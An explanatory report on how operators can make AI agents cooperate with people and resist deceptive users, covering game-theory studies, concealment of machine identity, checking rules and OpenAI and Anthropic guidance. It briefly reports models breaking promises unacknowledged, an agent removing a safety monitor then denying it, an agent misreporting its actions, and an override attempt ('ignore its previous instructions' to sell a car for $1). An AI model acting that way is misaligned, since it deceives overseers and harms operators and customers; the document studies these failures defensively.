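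Other tests suggest that operators can't assume agents will keep their promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through six one-off games. Each model was assigned a public promise to act in a certain way, saw what the other players had promised, and then chose privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, usually without acknowledging this in their reasoning.

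The researchers had assigned these promises, no people took part, and some of the broken promises harmed nobody. GPT-5.2 was much more reliable with people. When it stated a tit-for-tat rule in the chat before a round, its next move matched the rule 89% of the time. An operator that needs more certainty can have ordinary software carry out the stated rule, so the model explains the terms but can't break them.

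Conditional promises are harder to use in a single encounter where both sides choose at once, because the agent can't wait to see what the other person does. Sometimes the agent can arrange for the two sides to act in turn instead. An agent that hires a translator for a book could pay for each chapter on delivery, so that either side would gain less by cheating at any one point and both would have a reason to continue.

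### Rewards and punishments

An agent can also do more than return or withhold cooperation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 2,000 people, who played 20 rounds of a shared-pot game in groups of four. The game was like the one in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, in which contributing costs the individual but helps the group.

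Some participants believed that their three partners were humans and others that they were machines. In fact, every partner was a person, so any gap had to come from the label. In some groups, players could also give up some of their own earnings to reward or punish each other after every round. The gap is how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines:

| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
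|---|---|
| **See only the group's total** | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| **See what each player gave** | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| **Also reward** | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| **Also punish** | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| **Also reward or punish** | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could use both. Even then, the interval allows for a gap of up to 2.3 tokens.

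Compared with having only one of the tools, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought they were playing with machines and lowered them by 1 token among people who thought they were playing with humans. The fall was not statistically significant, but if it was real, it accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. An operator should therefore look at the level of cooperation as well as the gap, because the gap can also narrow when people cooperate less with humans.

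Makovi and colleagues noticed a pattern that may explain the result. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. They did this much less when punishment was also possible. The researchers found this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test.

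Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment seems to have accounted for most of the effect on cooperation. This is encouraging for an operator that would rather not penalise customers. But the people behind the supposed machines decided when to punish, and participants might react differently to an AI that punished more often or for worse reasons.

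Punishment among humans can look malicious and start a cycle of retaliation. Makovi and colleagues expect less of this when a machine does the punishing, because people don't think machines act out of spite. But a customer may well blame the company behind the machine. When people can't tell humans from machines and the aim is to raise cooperation overall, the researchers would probably use only rewards.

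### Should an agent hide that it is a machine?

If the word "machine" makes people less cooperative, an operator could avoid the problem by leaving it out. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured what an operator would gain by doing this. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a learning algorithm, and told some the truth about their partner and lied to others.

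When people believed their partner was human, they cooperated more with the bot than with an actual human, largely because the bot was better at keeping cooperation going. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which removed this advantage. The drop wasn't clear in the first round but appeared from the second, whatever the partner had done. Another 190 people were told that their partner was a bot and that people do better when they treat it like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

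Disclosure may reduce cooperation less for current agents than it did for the bot, which couldn't talk. People who knew they were chatting with GPT-5.2 cooperated at least as much as people who chatted with each other. Concealment may also be difficult. In the half of the experiment by Wang and colleagues where a partner could be a person or a machine, participants tended to judge correctly that the agents were machines, even though the agents had been instructed not to reveal it. But those participants knew their partner might be a machine, and somebody calling a shop might be less suspicious.

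Even if concealment worked perfectly, the moral objection to it would remain. Many people give up money in these games because they don't want to hurt another person, so an agent that poses as human gets that money under false pretences.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines must decide whether to let them hide that they are machines. People can't decide this case by case, because an agent that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it isn't one. They would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines sometimes deceive them.

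The researchers compare concealing a machine to holding orchestra auditions where a screen keeps the jury from seeing who is playing. But they point out that the screen makes hiring both fairer and more efficient, while concealing a machine may sacrifice respect for people to gain efficiency. The jury also knows about the screen. An operator has little need to trade respect for efficiency, because open conditions and conversation are available as alternatives.

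### Who may authorise an agent to penalise a person?

Grim trigger and tit for tat punish only by withholding further cooperation. A shop's agent does the same when it stops offering discounts to someone who has abused them. The operator can reasonably authorise this on its own, since nobody has a right to a discount. But the operator should not let the agent withhold something the shop owes a customer, such as a refund for faulty goods, because the customer abused a voucher last month.

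Fines, bans and reports to other companies can do people much more harm. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues apply the principle that people affected by a policy of concealment must agree to it. This principle is easier to follow with penalties, because asking for consent defeats concealment, while telling people about a penalty beforehand makes it a better deterrent. An operator therefore has no good reason to keep penalties secret.

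Publishing the terms gets only weak consent from customers, though. Few customers read them, and a tenant who has to use a landlord's agent can't easily refuse. The operator may also profit from its agent's mistakes. If an agent can keep a deposit whenever it decides a customer has cheated, every false accusation earns the operator money. A regulator or another body without a stake in the outcome should set the limits on penalties like this.

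The model shouldn't invent penalties during a conversation, because a user may talk it into punishing somebody else. Shapira and colleagues posed as an agent's operator and got it to email serious accusations about a named person to its whole mailing list. An agent that can ban customers could make the same mistake at the request of a customer's rival. The operator can reduce this risk by fixing the possible penalties and their maximum length in advance, and by requiring an employee to approve serious ones.

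Some penalties are unacceptable no matter who approves them. For example, a driverless car that braked sharply to teach an inconsiderate driver a lesson would endanger its passengers and everyone behind it.

People also need a way to challenge a penalty, because even a small error rate can affect many honest customers, as the one-in-six example shows. The agent should tell customers which action led to the penalty and how long it will last. A person with the authority to reverse the penalty should be able to compare the agent's records with what the customer says happened.

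## How can an agent guard against deceptive users and still serve honest ones?

An agent has to identify cheats before it can penalise them, and most of the people it deals with are honest. Checking everyone takes time and privacy from many honest people to stop a few liars, but believing everyone lets the liars profit and may lead other people to copy them.

An operator can weigh these costs with a simple rule. Suppose a share *f* of claims are false, a check catches a share *d* of the false ones, and paying a false claim loses *L*. A check then saves *f* × *d* × *L* on average, and is worth making if

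*f* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *C* is the full cost of the check, including the burden on honest users. The earlier calculation about inspecting returned goods was a simpler case, in which inspections caught every false claim and cost only the seller money.

In a hypothetical shop, 5% of refund claims are false, a check catches 80% of those, and each false claim costs $60. Checking a claim saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $60 = $2.40, so the shop can justify spending up to that much on each check. If 15% of claims were false, it could justify spending up to $7.20.

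A check that saves a shop money may still not be worth making once the burden on honest customers is counted. Suppose a check saves the shop an average of $2.40 per claim and takes $1 of staff time, and each honest customer would pay $2 to avoid the trouble. When 5% of claims are false, that trouble averages 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 per claim. This brings the total cost to $2.90, which is more than the check saves. But the shop pays only $1 of that, so if it ignores its customers' time, it will check too much, at least until annoyed customers go elsewhere.

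Checks also reject some honest claims. If this shop's check wrongly rejects 2% of them, checking 1,000 claims has these results:

| | 5% of claims false | 15% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| **False claims rejected** | 40 | 120 |
| **Honest claims rejected** | 19 | 17 |
| **Share of rejections that are mistakes** | 32% | 12% |

The check correctly accepts 98% of honest claims, but when 5% of claims are false, nearly a third of the people it rejects are honest. For every 1,000 claims checked, 19 honest people lose $60 each, a total of $1,140, or $1.14 per claim. *C* should include this loss, but a shop that counts only its own money would record it as a saving.

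If fake images mean that photographs expose only 20% of false claims instead of 80%, asking for a photograph saves only $0.60 per claim, and honest customers still have to take the picture. For a parcel that supposedly never arrived, the courier's delivery record is a better check because the customer can't alter it. The share of false claims may be higher in an automated channel if cheats prefer it, as they did in the coin-toss experiment.

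### Random checks and penalties

An operator can check a random share of claims to deter cheats. This deters selfish people only if they face a penalty when caught. If a shop merely refuses a false refund claim, a cheat loses nothing by trying.

Suppose a customer gains *G* from a successful lie and loses *F* if caught. If the shop checks a share *q* of claims and each check detects a lie with probability *d*, lying earns (1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdF* on average. It stops being profitable when *qd* reaches *G*/(*G* + *F*). If checks detect 80% of lies, the refund is $60 and the penalty is worth another $60, such as losing access to instant refunds, the shop must check 62.5% of claims. A penalty worth $240 reduces that to 25%.

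The larger penalty saves the shop money on checks, but honest customers lose the same amount on average, with the losses falling on fewer people. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 customers are honest and the check still rejects 2% of honest claims. With the smaller penalty, about 12 honest people lose $120 each, including the refund. With the larger one, about five lose $300 each. The average total is $1,425 in both cases.

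### Claims that an agent can't check

An agent often has no record to consult and must decide how far to trust the user. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave in such cases, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec.

Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that is best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are harmless or useful enough that Claude can help even if most senders have bad intentions.

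How an agent should respond depends on the stakes as well as the share of users who lie. Suppose 1,000 customers each report that a $15 mug arrived broken, and 50 of them are lying. The agent should pay them all, because that gives the liars only $750, while refusing them all would keep $14,250 from honest customers. Now suppose 1,000 people each ask the agent to send their $5,000 balance to a new bank account, and 50 of them are thieves. Here the agent should ask for proof of identity, because sending the money without it would lose $250,000, while asking delays honest customers by perhaps a day.

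This way of thinking also makes a refusal less insulting. An agent that asks everyone who sends the same message for proof doesn't need to decide whether a particular customer is a thief, and it can tell the customer that.

OpenAI (2025) used similar reasoning in its October 2025 Model Spec. In one example, somebody who claims to run a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods. The model should list the methods even though a thief could send the same message, but it should leave out detailed instructions. In another example, a man asks the model to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

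An agent has to guess what kind of person sends a given message, and that changes once people learn how the agent responds. If it pays whenever a customer writes that a mug arrived in three pieces, cheats will start writing that. An agent that sees one conversation at a time can't tell how many claims use the same wording, so the operator, who can, should give it this information or set the policy itself.

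### Instructions and facts

How much an agent should trust a message also depends on who sent it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator somewhat like a trusted employer and a user somewhat like a trusted adult member of the public, but to trust neither unconditionally. It also wants Claude to be more careful with requests to loosen a restriction than with requests to tighten one. For example, if a customer pretends to be the manager, the agent does no harm by obeying a request to stop swearing, but it would do harm by obeying a request for free stock.

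OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Its own rules come first, then those of the developer (usually the operator), then the user's. Text in quoted documents, web pages and the output of other software has no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec with the previous one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

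The 2025 edition has two examples involving shops. In one, a customer tells a car dealer's agent to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the agent should decline. In the other, the operator forbids free shipping but gives the agent a note of the customer's style preferences. The note includes a harmless request to thank people for shopping, but the customer has also written in it that the agent should grant them any shipping discount they ask for. The agent should follow the harmless request and still charge for delivery.

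This ranking determines which instructions an agent should follow, but not which facts it should believe. "Ship my order for free" is an instruction that the customer has no authority to give. "My order arrived broken" is a claim about the world, and the customer may be the only person who knows whether it is true. "Head office approved my discount" is a customer's report of someone else's instruction, so it should carry only the customer's authority until the agent finds the approval in the operator's records. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions. Claudius and its manager failed to do this when they accepted forged board documents.

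In the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI added guidance on how a model should use context, such as memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. Asking makes sense even if the sender is probably honest, because a changed account number makes fraud more likely, the payment may be hard to recover, and answering takes the user a few seconds.

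The same guidance forbids a model from letting inferred preferences override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. So if an agent remembers giving a customer three discounts, it shouldn't conclude that a fourth is allowed when the operator has forbidden discounts.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because they give more than enough reasons to settle the answer, and so teach a model little about handling difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is arguably one of these. It is less help to an agent dealing with a long-standing customer who makes a third plausible but slightly odd claim in a year.

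Models also don't always follow these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In tests before that edition, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how often a liar would succeed, but they suggest that an operator with money at stake needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

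### Safeguards outside the model

An operator can build protection into the software around the model. Each safeguard addresses a different failure:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited permissions** | A user talks the agent into something outside its job | The agent misuses permissions that it needs |
| **Spending caps** | One big loss, or many small ones, drains the account | Losses below the cap |
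| **Confirmation from records** | The agent believes a false claim about an order, a discount or someone's identity | Lies about things that no record covers |
| **Human approval** | The agent does something irreversible by mistake | The approver is deceived too, or approves out of habit |
| **Logs** | The agent gives a wrong account of what it did | The original mistake |
| **Appeal** | The agent refuses an honest user | Honest users who don't appeal |

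Narrow permissions matter most when many people can reach the agent. In the earlier example, 70 people each had a 3% chance of talking an agent into making everything in a shop free. If the agent could only take up to $10 off a customer's order, those 70 people would cost the shop at most $21 on average (70 × 0.03 × $10).

Caps need to cover totals as well as single transactions. An agent whose only limit is $80 per purchase can still spend $4,000 in 50 purchases. A cap on discounts alone may shift the losses elsewhere. When Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, discounts fell but refunds and store credits rose. An operator should therefore cap the combined value of everything the agent can give away.

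OpenAI's 2025 edition describes a way to record such limits, which it calls a scope of autonomy. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, lists what it will book and from which account, and asks the user to confirm. OpenAI recommends recording the permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline in a structured form, so that the platform can enforce and audit them. Ordinary software can then block a payment of $4,001, however persuasive the user is. If the limit exists only in the model's instructions, a user may persuade the model to exceed it.

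Records can help an agent check claims about the past, such as what a customer ordered or whether a manager approved a discount, but they must be independent of the person making the claim. If someone asks to change their bank details, the operator should confirm the request using the phone number already on file, not one given in the request. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested mistakenly sought confirmation through an account that was supposedly stolen.

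Human approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, because a person who has to approve everything stops reading the requests closely. OpenAI similarly warns in the 2025 edition that too many trivial confirmations could lead users to approve every request automatically. It also recommends making actions reversible where possible. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, the agent can offer to archive them instead. Archiving lowers *L*, the loss from a mistake in the checking rule, so the agent can be more trusting without risking much harm.

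The 2026 edition gives this guidance less authority. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from its highest level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. He cites an AI's opinion that the change makes little practical difference because users could already do much the same. Still, an operator that always wants a person to approve deletions should enforce that requirement in software.

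Logs should come from software that the agent can't edit. Constantin says that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The agent that wrongly reported deleting an emailed secret is a less dramatic example.

Appeals correct mistakes only for people who use them. In the invented shop, a check of 1,000 claims wrongly rejects 19. If all 19 customers appeal and a reviewer corrects 90% of the mistakes, about two remain, but if only half appeal, about ten remain. The agent should explain how to appeal in the same message as the refusal. Some cheats will appeal too, so the reviewer needs better evidence than the agent had to tell them from honest customers.

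These safeguards make sense for the failures they address, but Project Vend couldn't show how much each one helps. An operator could estimate this by switching on one safeguard for a random half of customers and comparing the two groups on losses, wrongful refusals and time spent.

### Visible checks and honesty statements

An operator can also try to discourage lying, for example by telling customers how it checks claims. In the German card experiment, students who knew the rules for checks and penalties lied no more to a machine than to a person.

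Announcing checks changes what people expect. In the laptop study with audits, participants who read about the audits rated how likely the shop was to detect the missing £200 at 6.03 on a seven-point scale, against 3.32 among those who read that it wouldn't notice. But Espartel and colleagues don't report whether reading about the audits made people less willing overall to keep the money. An operator that announces checks also has to carry them out, because a false warning is a lie and cheats will discover that nothing happens.

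Many forms ask people to sign a statement that their answers are true, but some of the evidence that such reminders work has failed to replicate. Espartel and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Mazar and colleagues, in which reminding people of their moral standards reduced cheating even when nobody was watching. In one of the paper's best-known experiments, people tried to recall the Ten Commandments before reporting their own test scores. When 25 laboratories repeated that experiment, they found no such effect (Verschuere and colleagues, 2018).

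A larger, more recent experiment is more encouraging. Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, who played a tax game for real money. Ten of the oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording clearly matters, but the experts the researchers consulted failed to predict which oaths would work best. The game didn't involve an AI agent, so a promise to a chatbot could have a weaker effect, particularly if people promise honestly because they feel somebody is listening.

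An oath takes an honest customer only a few seconds, so it could be worthwhile even if it deters only a few liars. In the invented shop, where 5% of claims are false, an oath that stopped one liar in ten would save 0.05 × 0.1 × $60 = $0.30 per claim.

Specific questions may help for a similar reason. An agent that asks "How much was your suitcase worth?" lets a customer round up without feeling like a liar. If it asks for a list of the contents, a customer who wants to inflate the claim has to make up an item, such as a camera. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated less when they had to spell out the lie, but they studied lying through a machine rather than to one, so applying their finding here is plausible but untested. Asking for a long list also burdens honest travellers who have just lost their luggage.

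After finding that a reminder of being judged didn't help, Espartel and colleagues recommend human oversight, auditable records, and services that combine people with AI, but they didn't test whether oversight or a combined service works. The coin-toss experiment supports human involvement more directly, because students cheated less when a person received their reports. An operator could apply this without putting an employee in every conversation. The agent might say, truthfully, "A member of our claims team reads some of these reports each week." A good test would show that sentence to a random half of customers and compare how many claims from each half turn out to be false.

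### Privacy, accusations and unequal burdens

Every check requires information, some of it private. A photograph of a broken lamp can also show the customer's living room, and a medical certificate submitted to cancel a flight reveals an illness. An operator should ask only for what will settle the claim and delete it once the appeal period ends. KIberblick explains that the 2026 Model Spec requires models to respect the context in which somebody shared information. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same principle, an agent shouldn't bring evidence from a refund claim into a sales conversation.

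An agent should record suspicions even more carefully than evidence. The Spec asks models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. If an agent saves "customer made a false claim" when it only found a photograph odd, the next agent may treat the guess as fact. The agent should instead record what was odd about the photograph and that nobody confirmed the suspicion.

An agent should also word a refusal so that it doesn't accuse someone who may be honest. "I can't find this delivery in the courier's records, so I need one more detail" allows for a mistake by the courier, so it is better than "Your claim appears fraudulent." OpenAI's 2025 edition forbids models from adopting the goal of enforcing laws or morality, including by reporting people on their own initiative. An agent that suspects fraud should therefore pass the case to the operator's staff, not to the police or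 other shops.

Espartel and colleagues suggest aiming safeguards at customers who are more likely to cheat, such as anonymous users and people with a weak moral identity. This could reduce the number of checks, but a shop can't observe moral identity and would have to rely on signs such as a new account or a shared address, which many students, migrants and people who have just left a violent partner also have. Random checks spread the burden evenly, but more of them fall on customers who are unlikely to cheat.

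Even identical checks can burden people unequally. Suppose people with old phones are as honest as people with new ones, but the photo check wrongly rejects 6% of honest claims from people with old phones and 1% from people with new ones. Out of 950 honest claims from each group, it would reject 57 from people with old phones and about ten from people with new ones. People who write in a second language, or who can't easily photograph an object because of a disability, could have similar problems. An operator can reduce the gap by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a courier's record, a phone call or an inspection when the courier next visits.

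An operator can look for such a gap by submitting test claims itself. Staff could photograph the same broken lamp with an old phone and a new one, describe it in fluent and in halting English, and count how often the agent accepts each version. This avoids much of the need to collect data on customers' disabilities, languages or incomes, which would be another intrusion.
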